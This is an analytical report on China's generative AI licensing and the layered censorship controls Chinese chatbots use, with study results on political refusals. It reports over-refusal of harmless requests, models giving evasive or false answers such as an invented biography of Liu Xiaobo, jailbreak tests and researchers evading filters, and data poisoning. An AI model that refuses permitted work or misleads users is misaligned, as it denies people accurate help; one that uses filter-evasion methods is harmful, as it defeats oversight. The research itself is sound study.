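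The evidence for licensing is stronger, because a company that doesn't satisfy officials has to change its model and can't launch until they accept it. Cui, Fan and colleagues describe filing as a key link between development and market access, and they offer their guide partly to help applicants avoid repeated revisions and returned applications.

Sheehan's description therefore fits a company that wants to release its own chatbot. Zhang's description fits the lighter process for apps, and perhaps the early months, when officials were still working out the procedure. The CAC seems to have built a licensing system for models and a registration system for most of the products that use them.

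The licensing system is unusual because a company can't formally fail. A lawyer told Bit Wise that a company that doesn't pass adjusts its model and tries again, and that some may repeat this for a long time. A company that never receives a refusal has little to appeal against. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so nobody outside the government can calculate a failure rate.

### What it takes to pass

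Davies's *Communist AI?* summarises Financial Times reporting that officials ask about political topics and President Xi Jinping. One company told the newspaper that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some "guessing and adjusting". Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected forbidden content to be the main concern. The China Media Project likewise calls filing a laborious process that primarily tests whether a model is likely to violate core socialist values.

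Companies have reason to aim well above the written pass marks. NetEase recommends a refusal rate of 97 percent and advises developers to keep 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, far more than the standard's minimum.

The government's test is harder to game than the developer's own because its questions are secret. But a company that doesn't know which answer officials objected to may restrict everything near the likely subject, including answers that drew no objection. The standard's coarse limit on over-refusal does little to prevent this.

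An approval is also weak evidence of how controllable a model is. It shows that officials were satisfied with the answers they saw, but not how many questions they asked, how often the model failed, or whether they tried any jailbreaks.

### The number of approvals

Bit Wise reported 190 successful filings by August 2024. The total reached 302 by the end of that year, including 238 new in 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) records another 446 completed filings in 2025. In the latest official count, 1,245 services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, and another 955 apps had registered by the lighter route, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Generative AI Services That Have Completed Filing (September to October 2026)* (2026).

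| Period | New filings | Total filings | Total registered apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | not available |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 435 |
| January to April 2026 | 120 | 868 | 530 |
| May and June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 598 |
| July and August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September and October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 955 |

The summer figures come from CAC notices carried by the Chinese news outlets TMTPost, in *CAC: 988 Generative AI Services Had Completed Filing by 30 June* (2026), and Yicai, in *CAC: 124 More Generative AI Services Completed Filing in July and August* (2026). The figures for January to April are the totals minus the new filings.

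The pace of filings roughly doubled during 2026, from 30 a month in the first four months to about 63 a month in the next six. In April the CAC began a campaign against AI services that had skipped filing or registration. The timing suggests that the campaign brought some of these services into the system, although local subsidies, faster processing or more new products could also explain the increase. At the autumn rate, officials were approving about two models a day across the country. They could still test each model thoroughly if provincial offices share the work, but the CAC has not published how much time they spend on each one.

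### Supervision after release

The CAC stays in contact with AI companies after their services launch, much as it does with social media platforms, according to Bit Wise. It also runs periodic campaigns, and Xinhua's *CAC Carries Out First Phase of Campaign Against Disorder in AI Applications* (2026) describes the early results of one that began in April. Officials looked for missing filings, weak filters, unlabeled AI-generated content, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in training data. By early July, authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents, and had removed nine open-source datasets.

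That is almost nine times the 1,586 services and apps that had completed filing or registration by the end of June. The comparison is loose because a single app can host many agents, but it suggests that a lot of generative AI was reaching the public either without approval or in forms that officials had never tested.

Xinhua also lists changes at particular companies:

- Huawei's app store added a check on whether generative AI apps have completed filing and label their output.
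- Alibaba improved its keyword blocking and its digital fingerprinting, which compares content with known forbidden material.
- Zhipu built a model to review text and other media, with cross-checks for conversations in which the user's intention reverses over several turns.
- MiniMax identified and blocked attempts to use AI to write viruses and phishing software.
- DeepSeek added software to its data collection and preparation that looks for anomalies, to stop malicious samples from secretly manipulating a model.

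Some of this goes beyond the national standard, whose question tests don't cover long conversations and whose risk list has no separate entry for hacking. Regulators can evidently press for new safeguards without waiting for a new standard. Officials in Zhejiang province also had companies run frequent regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check that nothing has got worse. This fills a gap, because the standard requires a new assessment only after an "important" update.

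But Xinhua was republishing the CAC's own account. That account is good evidence that companies responded to pressure, but because it gives no error rates from before or after the changes, it is weak evidence that their new safeguards work. Counts of deleted items are weak evidence too, because a large number could mean that enforcement is effective, that violations are common, or both.

In the second phase, officials found failures in what AI products themselves had generated. Agents on several platforms had pornographic material in their descriptions and conversations, according to Xinhua's *CAC Carries Out Second Phase of Campaign Against Disorder in AI Applications* (2026). Operators that refused to correct such problems faced warnings, fines, removal from app stores and closure. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also began spot checks on apps already in their stores. These phone makers control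 much of what users can easily install, so their cooperation lets the CAC reach small developers that it might never inspect itself.

### The withdrawal of custom personas

The rules on humanlike AI, in force since 15 July 2026, apply to services that offer sustained emotional interaction. They address over-reliance and addiction, which are much harder to specify than a forbidden subject. According to a University of Cologne analysis, a provider that detects a user becoming over-reliant or addicted must alert them, for example with a pop-up window. It must also remind every user who continues for more than two hours, and it must not prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving. Providers must carry out a security assessment at launch, after major technical changes, and when a service passes one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

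A provider can use a timer for the two-hour reminder, but to detect dependence it has to judge a person's state of mind from a pattern of use, because each message may be unobjectionable on its own. The pattern may also be ambiguous, since a lonely user and an enthusiastic language student may both talk to the same character every evening.

ByteDance and Alibaba responded by removing the feature that let users build their own characters. Custom agents on ByteDance's Doubao were due to go offline on 15 July, and users would be unable to view or recover the related data after 15 October. Alibaba's Qwen set shutdown dates of 10 July for humanlike and user-created agents and 15 July for its broader agent functions. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, adds that Tencent had removed a similar feature from Yuanbao in June, and that users protested about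 losing their chat histories. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots* (2026) reports that people used the characters for language learning and scenario-based writing as well as companionship, and that agents that carry out tasks such as shopping or booking stayed.

The episode is strong evidence of the state's control over companies. Three of the largest had removed user-designed characters from their popular assistants by the day the rules took effect. It is much weaker evidence of the companies' control over their models, because none of them demonstrated a character that could recognise a user's dependence and respond properly. Removing the feature also ended its harmless uses, so it resembles over-refusal at the level of a whole product.

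The companies' reasons are uncertain. Doubao cited only "product function adjustments". The companies may have been unable to meet the requirements, or decided that the feature wasn't worth the cost of compliance. They may also have wanted to see how strictly officials would enforce the rules before risking a penalty. User-designed characters are particularly hard to make compliant because the provider can't test each one before somebody starts talking to it.

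Approval was still possible under the rules. The CAC listed one service that offers humanlike interaction among the 133 that completed filing in September and October. A provider that designs its own characters has far fewer to test, and can change or remove them itself.

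## How developers restrict what their models say

A Chinese company can stop or change a chatbot's answer at seven points. It can filter the training data, train the model on approved answers and refusals, block the question, block the results of a web search, block the answer, end the conversation, or suspend the user's account. *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (Deng, 2024), a presentation on Alibaba's methods, also describes controls ranging from training and launch to the spread of a model's output.

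*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a study by Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues for the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, compared what five Chinese services sent to a user's computer with what appeared on the screen. One example in their slides is a request to Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, for information about mass surveillance in China. The request passed the input filter, and Qwen searched the web and found pages from Wikipedia, Human Rights Watch and *MIT Technology Review*. Qwen then began an answer that described a mobile app used for surveillance in Xinjiang and the arbitrary detention of Muslims there. Before the answer was complete, it triggered an output filter, and the screen showed only a warning about inappropriate content.

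Neither post-training nor the input filter had blocked the subject, and the study found no search filter on Qwen. Only the output filter could still stop the answer, and by then the model had done most of the work of answering.

### Filtering the training data

A developer that wants to keep Xinjiang out of its chatbot's answers can start by removing the subject from the training data, which is the deepest but most expensive form of control. But Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to remove all objectionable material from such a large dataset, and a model can also make up forbidden statements it never read. Web search further weakens this control by giving the model new text that no one filtered during training.

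Alibaba and a research institute in Fujian jointly published *Large Language Model's Training Data White Paper*, in which Fu, Wang and colleagues ask the state to relax its advance limits on training data and rely on controlling output and on remedies after something goes wrong. They object mainly to privacy and copyright rules, which required developers to record all the personal information in their data and get consent for it, and to find and delete material that might infringe someone's rights. They warn that a shortage of data is already holding back China's attempt to catch up in large models.

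Fu and colleagues don't ask for permission to train on subversive text, but two of their other arguments apply to political content. The first is that deleting harmful material can make a model less safe. They would rather label harmful samples than remove them all, because a model trained on labelled examples gets better at recognising risks. For example, a model that has never seen the coded phrases people use for the 1989 crackdown will probably struggle to recognise a question that uses them.

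They also report a shortage of text that expresses Chinese values, which they think translation can't fix because translated text carries the values of its original language. They partly blame the authorities' heavy use of deletion to govern the internet, which has left less good Chinese text online. If they are right, earlier censorship has made it harder to train the kind of model the Interim Measures call for.

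Alibaba has an obvious commercial interest in looser data rules, but its argument is reasonable, and the national standard later moved in the same direction when it dropped the earlier ban on training with blocked foreign information. *JT-Safe* (2025) differs from Alibaba in emphasis and calls better training data the cornerstone of a trustworthy model, though mostly in relation to false statements. The drawback of Alibaba's approach is that the model learns more about forbidden subjects, so every later layer of control has more to block.

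### Training on approved answers and refusals

Post-training is useful to a censor mainly because the approved answers it produces look like any others. A user who gets the official account of an event sees no warning and may not realise that anything is missing.

The weakness of training is that the model doesn't always do what it was trained to do. Ablove and colleagues found that questions a model itself refused at least once drew such a refusal in only three of five runs on average. They also asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post. Once it called his departure a normal rotation of officials, and the other four times it cited reports of an extramarital affair. These are side observations in a study of filters, but one would expect such variation from a system that draws its words at random.

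Training can also work on one model and fail on another from the same company. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) includes a multiple-choice question about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which China and the Philippines both claim. DeepSeek-R1 gave a safe reply without choosing an option, while DeepSeek-V3 chose an answer that the evaluators marked wrong.

Training a model harder to avoid unsafe answers may make it refuse harmless requests too. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe, scored a small Qwen model's answers during further training. In one version, a safe answer earned 1 point and any other answer earned 0. The model's refusal rate on a test of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts rose from 12.9 to 96.6 percent. If that rate covers all the prompts, the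 model must have refused almost two thirds of the harmless ones.

The other version also rewarded helpfulness. If *h* is the score that another model gives an answer for helpfulness, the reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} \min(-10,\, h) & \text{if the answer is unsafe} \\ \min(-5,\, h) & \text{if it is a refusal} \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The reward scored a refusal higher than an unsafe answer but lower than a safe and useful one. With this reward, the refusal rate fell to 5.3 percent, and an independent guard model still rated 98.1 percent of the answers safe. A second judge, a larger Qwen model, rated only 86.5 percent safe. The prompts covered general harms, not politics, but the method would suit a developer that has to meet the national standard's limit on over-refusal.

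### Testing the filters of five services

Ablove and colleagues tested where companies' external filters act. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 sensitive questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, their software entered all 240 versions into Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, with web search turned on and a new conversation for every question. They ran the full set five times, for a total of 6,000 tests.

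The researchers also captured and decrypted the traffic between their browser and each company's server. A refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look the same on screen, but the traffic usually shows which one occurred.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | Total blocked at least once | Most common place of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 of 80 | 61 of 80 | 66 of 80 | 186 of 240 | output (79% of blocks) |
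| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | output (62%) |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | input (89%) |

The table counts only blocks by filters. Doubao's total is low, but its model may have declined or evaded some of the other 226 questions.

The tests also took place outside mainland China. Ablove and colleagues tested the services from the United States, and smaller checks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found similar blocking. Users in China may well face stricter filters, as Batke and Edelson's comparison of servers suggests.

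### Input filters

When the input filter on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese, along with a question about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June. Ablove and colleagues found that every question blocked by an input filter contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter on its own. This strongly suggests keyword matching, which Chinese platforms had used for years before chatbots.

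Keyword matching is fast and uses little computing power, and a company can add a new term within minutes of an order from the authorities. The national standard requires a keyword list, which also gives the company something definite to show a regulator. Because the filter acts before the model starts, a blocked prompt never produces an answer that the company would have to hide.

A keyword filter checks the wording of a question, not the answer. Kimi blocked "Who is the leader of China?" in Simplified Chinese but allowed it in Traditional Chinese. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed territory in English but usually answered the same two fully in Chinese. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao each blocked the same questions in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. There is no obvious political reason for these differences. More likely, the companies built a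 separate list for each language and never compared them.

### Search filters

A chatbot that searches the web can bring in foreign reporting that its developer kept out of the training data, a problem that earlier chatbots didn't have. The 33 websites that appeared most often in the search results included seven that China's national firewall blocks, among them Wikipedia and the *New York Times*.

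Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before it had fetched any search results. Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat blocked some questions after the results came back but before the model started its answer. Blocks at this stage made up nearly a third of Kimi's total. They prevented the model from summarising a forbidden source, but the links had already reached the user's computer.

Excluding questions it blocked at input, DeepSeek answered 88 percent of questions when it skipped the search and 22 percent when it completed one. Foreign sources may have led the model to write things that the output filter caught. DeepSeek may also have searched mainly for questions about recent events, which are more likely to be sensitive, so the study can't show how much of the difference the search caused.

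When Wikipedia was among the results, DeepSeek blocked 28 of 33 answers, while Qwen blocked 34 of 373, so the source alone clearly didn't determine whether an answer was blocked. A company can also avoid trouble by favouring sources it controls. Baidu-Chat returned a Baidu link 45 percent of the time, and 22 percent of Doubao's results came from a news platform owned by its parent company, ByteDance. Both companies also have commercial reasons to favour their own sources.

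### Output filters

An output filter can catch a forbidden answer to an innocent question, which an input filter can't, but output filters were much less consistent in the study. Services blocked 349 questions at output at least once, but only 29 of these, or about 8 percent, were blocked at that stage in all five runs. The study had only 240 question versions, so the 349 must count some more than once, presumably because several services blocked them. The paper's figures for individual services add up to 32 instead of 29, but the difference doesn't affect the result.

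The filters themselves may still be reliable. The model writes a different answer each time, so a filter that applies exactly the same rule will block some versions and pass others. Services most reliably blocked questions that almost always lead to the same sensitive words. The cause makes little difference to the user. If a service blocks the answer to a question four times out of five, someone who asks five times has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one answer.

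Output filters are also crude and sometimes block answers that Chinese law doesn't forbid. In one run, Qwen correctly named Xi Jinping as China's leader and described his role in neutral terms, but the filter hid the answer.

The filters on all five services acted late, blocking an answer only after part or all of it had been sent to the user's computer. On DeepSeek and Qwen, the hidden answers were on average nearly as long as ordinary ones, while Kimi stopped earlier. Baidu-Chat sent the complete text but displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. On several services, the text was briefly visible before a warning replaced it.

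The companies could have prevented this leak by checking the whole answer before sending any of it, but users would have had to wait. The leak also shows that the models often still produced the forbidden content, so on these questions the companies controlled what the user saw more than what the model wrote. Under the national standard, which took effect eight months after the tests, such an answer would apparently count against the model even if a filter later hid it.

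Ablove and colleagues also evaded the filters for every question that the services had blocked at input or output.

These five companies faced heavy penalties, and none relied on training alone. They kept the older methods because keyword matching is predictable, even though it blocks many harmless conversations and misses forbidden ones that are worded differently.

### How much a filter adds

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, gives figures for the model with and without a filter. After each turn of a conversation, the filter compares the user's question with a keyword list. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven written rules, and the system may then retract the answer. One rule requires compliance with local policies and laws, and another bans teaching people how to get around network restrictions.

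This design saves computing power because the large model reviews only the conversations that the keyword list has flagged. However, the model never reviews a forbidden answer if the question contains no listed word. The public service probably had other filters, since Ablove and colleagues saw DeepSeek block some questions before any answer began and cut off some answers partway through.

DeepSeek tested the system on 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English. The question categories covered discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, but not politics.

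| DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe answers | Refusals | Safe, informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 69.2% |
| With filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 64.2% |
| With jailbreaks, without filter | 85.9% | 1.9% | 12.2% |
| With jailbreaks and filter | 4.3% | 87.3% | 8.4% |

On direct questions, the filter removed about two thirds of the unsafe answers, along with a few that were safe and informative. When the testers added jailbreaks, the model's own training prevented very few unsafe answers, and nearly all the protection came from the filter. The test included only risky questions, so it doesn't measure how often the filter would retract answers to ordinary ones.

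### Ended conversations and suspended accounts

Some services respond to a sensitive word by ending the conversation. Yu described this practice in early 2024 in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. If a listed term appeared in the question or the answer, the user had to start again. Baidu-Chat's traffic in 2025 still contained a field called "needClearHistory", which was active every time the service blocked a question before searching.

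A user may lead a model towards a forbidden answer over several messages, which a filter that checks one message at a time could miss. Ending the conversation deletes this context, but it also deletes everything else in the conversation, perhaps including an hour of work on an essay that mentioned a politically sensitive person.

The final measure is to restrict the user. Alibaba's *Model Governance* lists warnings, account limits and the suspension or termination of access to Qwen, based on automated checks, human review and user reports. Suspension can be a strong deterrent in China, where chatbots commonly require a phone number tied to the owner's identity card, so a banned user can't easily open a new account. It also makes errors in the earlier layers more serious, because a wrongly flagged user can lose access. For example, a historian who asks about the Cultural Revolution every day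 will set off a crude keyword filter far more often than someone who tries once to make the model produce a forbidden slogan.

### Newer guard models

Since the March 2025 tests, Chinese developers have published guard models that could fix some of these problems. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard checks an answer while the model is still writing it, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To train it, the developers cut off unsafe answers at successive points and had several models continue from each point. They marked the place where at least 85 percent of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and another model agreed that the text was already unsafe. In about 86 percent of 813 test answers, the guard model first flagged a problem in the same sentence that human annotators had chosen.

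*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* also describes connecting the guard model to a system that goes back when it detects unsafe text and tries to steer the chatbot's model towards a better answer. If a service held back each sentence until it was checked, the forbidden text would never leave the server, and the user might not notice the intervention.

Alibaba's filter, Qwen3Guard, sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the operator decides whether to treat controversial text as safe or unsafe. One of its categories is "politically sensitive topics", which Alibaba defines as the deliberate spread of false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. On Alibaba's in-house set of Chinese political prompts, the largest version scored 88.6 out of 100 in its strict setting, on a measure that combines the share of harmful prompts a filter catches with the share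 of flagged prompts that are harmful. The best filter from outside Alibaba scored 48.3, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 19.8.

The foreign guard models may have lacked training on Chinese political falsehoods, or the test may count true but unwelcome statements as harmful, which a foreign developer would have no reason to do. The published definition doesn't show which explanation is right, because that depends on who decides what is false.

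Later work has made such filters easier to adjust. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes guard models that give a risk category, a confidence level and an explanation. They keep risk detection separate from the policy for handling risks, so an operator can change the policy while the system is running. In principle, a company could use the same detector for a strict service in China and a more permissive service abroad. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains a filter to forecast whether an answer is about to become unsafe, using possible continuations that Qwen3Guard has scored.

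These publications report benchmark results, and a company may publish a guard model without using it in its own chatbot. Ablove and colleagues warned that the leaks they found might not last, since all five services were changing quickly. But keyword lists remained in use, and Alibaba was still improving its keyword blocking during the 2026 campaign.

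## How consistently Chinese models withhold political content

Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, called for an end to one-party rule in China and went to prison for it. When researchers asked a DeepSeek model about him, it apologised and said it could not answer, which is hard censorship. Another Chinese model said he was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. This false biography works as soft censorship, even if the model invented it only because it had learned little about Liu. A test that counts refusals would record it as an ordinary answer.

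In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed what 14 models wrote about 2,371 political figures. To find soft censorship, they looked for praise or accusations that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned and one model left out. Wenxiaoyan, a Baidu chatbot, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out a good deal about them. However, the evidence for those omissions is thin. On accusations of crimes, the models reached 80 percent agreement for only nine of 57 people born in China. Wenxiaoyan also gave shorter answers than most models, and the standard for what an answer should mention was based on the answers of a mostly Western group of models.

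### Refusals and false answers in the earlier models

The false biography comes from *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, which Pan and Xu published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked most models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

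| Model | Year | Refusals in Chinese | Wholly inaccurate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five non-Chinese models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

An answer counted as wholly inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Some failed answers disputed the question or made something up. Others evaded the question. One Chinese model described internet censorship as managing the internet in accordance with the law and never mentioned how the government blocks websites.

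Counting false answers along with refusals raises the failure rate most for DeepSeek. If the 22 percent is a share of all its responses, DeepSeek failed to give a usable answer 58 percent of the time. If it is a share of only the responses that weren't refusals, the total is about 50 percent. Some of the false answers are ordinary errors, since the GPT models also got 6 to 10 percent wrong.

The three models from 2023 were among China's first chatbots, so their rates are now mainly of historical interest. DeepSeek's average also doesn't show how consistently it refused. It could have refused about a third of the questions every time, or each question about a third of the time. In the second case, someone who asked the same question three times would have a 95 percent chance of getting at least one reply that wasn't a refusal. DeepSeek's behavior was probably somewhere between the two, because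 refusals varied from run to run in Ablove and colleagues' tests.

### Whether regulation causes the difference

Pan and Xu suspect that Chinese regulation is an important cause, but they also consider other explanations. Chinese developers train on text that has already been censored. They may serve customers who want different things from a chatbot, and in 2023 they had less computing power and expertise than their American competitors.

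All the models refused somewhat more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. This suggests that censored Chinese text isn't the whole explanation, since if it were, Chinese models should refuse far more often in Chinese.

Pan and Xu separately examined 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that the government allows people to discuss or publicises itself. The Chinese models refused these much less often and came closer to the foreign models. This counts against weak technology and general caution as explanations for the refusals, since both should affect both sets of questions. It is a weaker test of the training-text explanation, because censored text has its largest gaps on the most sensitive subjects.

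The version of ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested came out before the Interim Measures took effect, and it refused far less than the later Chinese models. That fits the idea that regulation caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and they note that its academic origins might also explain the difference. They stress that their study is observational and can't establish that regulation was the cause.

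Western models can show what censored training text does by itself, because their developers don't have to satisfy the CAC. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training. They found text from 325 of 326 websites known to follow Chinese information controls. They then asked seven Western models about censored terms, dissidents and other sensitive subjects, using the same wording in the Simplified characters of mainland China and the Traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

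The script of the prompt alone could change the answer. When prompted in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described the Uyghurs' language, festivals and farming, and ended with "some tense relations" between Uyghurs and Han people. When prompted in Traditional characters, it described state surveillance, camps and genocide. Ahmed and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish text from Baidu's censored encyclopedia from text in Chinese Wikipedia. For four of the seven models, the classifier marked significantly more answers as resembling censored text when the prompts were in Simplified rather than Traditional characters.

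Refusals didn't follow this pattern. The seven models gave 7,850 refusals in Simplified characters and 9,835 in Traditional, and the largest group involved sexual terms. GPT-4o, one of the four models with the more censored-looking answers, refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. Censored training text can evidently produce soft censorship without anyone intending it, and the effect may well be larger in Chinese models if they learn from more of that text. But censored training text is a much less convincing explanation for refusing a third of all questions, because developers mostly create refusals through post-training and filters.

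Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, address some of the remaining explanations by comparing each model with itself. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. The Chinese models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, were substantially more likely to refuse the version set in China. General caution can't explain why a model would help with a petition in Atlanta but not with the same petition in Shanghai.

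The Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found that human censors acted similarly, often leaving criticism online but removing posts that could lead people to organise. Ordinary customer demand is unlikely to explain this pattern.

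Liu and colleagues don't claim to know whether regulation, training text or something else caused the pattern. Their comparison between countries was also inconclusive. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones. But with only four models on each side, 17 of the 70 possible ways to assign the country labels would have produced a difference at least as large.

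The best and most direct evidence that regulation matters is that officials question models about politics before release, and companies retrain the ones that give unacceptable answers. It is uncertain how much of the total effect comes from this pressure.

### DeepSeek's reasoning and its answers

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so researchers can check whether the answer leaves out anything in the reasoning. In February and March 2025, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara asked the model in Chinese to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, an archive of material that Chinese censors have suppressed (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025).

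Only 12 topics, or 1.9 percent, led to an outright block, four with an error message and eight with a blank reply. For another 72 topics, about 11 percent, the reasoning mentioned the topic's keywords but the final answer contained none of them. Counting only the blocks would therefore have caught one in seven of the 84 suspicious cases. Legal institutions, politics and history had the highest rates, while technology and the environment had no cases.

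Missing keywords are a crude sign of censorship, because an answer can discuss a subject in other words, or repeat every keyword and still mislead. Qiu and colleagues found no such cases among 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, but they had dropped "in China" from those prompts, and the phrase itself may have affected the answers.

The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treated the answer V3 wrote as the one R1 should have given. R1's answers left out words such as "transparency" and "fact" more often than V3's did. This comparison is weaker because V3 has its own restrictions and style.

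Pan and Xu measured a refusal rate of 36 percent for DeepSeek, while Qiu and colleagues measured 1.9 percent. Pan and Xu counted apologies as refusals, but Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blank replies. The two teams also asked different questions, and neither figure is a general refusal rate for DeepSeek.

Asking different versions of a model the same questions avoids this problem. SpeechMap, a platform run by a pseudonymous developer, compares how models handle contentious subjects. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites SpeechMap data to show that V3-0324, DeepSeek's March 2025 upgrade, was more evasive on sensitive questions than the original V3. Wiggers's *DeepSeek's updated R1 AI model is more censored, test finds* (2025) reports that SpeechMap's developer tested an updated R1 two months later and called it the most censored DeepSeek model yet on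 criticism of the Chinese government.

The China Media Project links the March change to DeepSeek's new customers. By the end of February, a monitoring service had counted 72 local governments that were adapting the company's model for public services. DeepSeek would have good reason to be careful with such customers, but most of the evidence for the link is that the timing fits. Whatever the reason for the change, the versions show that a developer can make a model more restrictive within months while also making it more capable.

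### Models released in 2026

The most useful figures for recent models come from *InfoOps Bench* (2026), in which Quelle, Bright and colleagues test whether models will write social media posts that spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns. They suspected that some Chinese models scored well only by avoiding politics, so they added two sets of 50 claims. One set contained harmless claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics. The other contained claims that were critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests.

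The table gives the share of responses in which the model wrote a post that kept the claim at full strength. Refusals and posts that weaken the claim both lower this share, so it reflects hard censorship and some soft censorship.

| Model | Harmless claims | Claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
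| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

Three of the four Chinese models held back far more on China than on harmless subjects. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, fell by 55 to 78 points on China, far more than any American model. A small fall would mean little, since the American model GPT-5.6 Sol also fell by 18 points.

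Moonshot's filter blocked 55 of the 200 requests for posts critical of China before Kimi K3 could reply. Kimi wrote the post as requested in roughly 48 of the remaining 145 cases, or about a third, so the filter only partly explains why so few requests succeeded.

Chinese models differ from one another as strikingly as they differ from American models. DeepSeek's two V4 models fall under the same rules, yet the Pro version wrote more than twice as many of the critical posts as the other. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote nearly all of them. Quelle and colleagues tested only in English and reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models. They can't tell whether a restriction comes from post-training or a filter, so GLM 5.2 may have had lighter training or no political filter on OpenRouter.

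### Differences by language

Tests in English probably understate the content controls on GLM. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with an earlier version, GLM-5, and three other Chinese models. The models answered 40 questions about each of 36 countries, plus Taiwan, first in English and then in Mandarin. Claude, another AI model, scored how far each answer drifted from the country in question towards official Chinese positions. The figures below show how often material about China displaced much or all of an answer on the ten most sensitive topics.

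| Model | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% |

Training data may explain why answers differ by language. In TechCrunch's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a linguist at Saarland University says a model trained on little Chinese-language criticism of the government is less likely to write any. But Qwen's answers hardly changed between languages, so developers' choices evidently matter too. Each question was asked only once per language, and OpenRouter can send a request to hosts that add their own instructions. Small differences between models are therefore unreliable, but GLM-5's jump is much too large to dismiss for these reasons.

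The type of censorship can also change with the language. Liu and colleagues found that the models shifted from refusing towards deflecting in Chinese. Counting only refusals would therefore miss more of the censorship in Chinese, the language that matters most to the CAC.

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) reports a difference in the opposite direction. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Traditional Chinese and English. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English, and Qwen 2.5 passed three in Chinese and two in English. Ko suggests that developers deliberately tuned the models to spread Beijing's narratives to English speakers.

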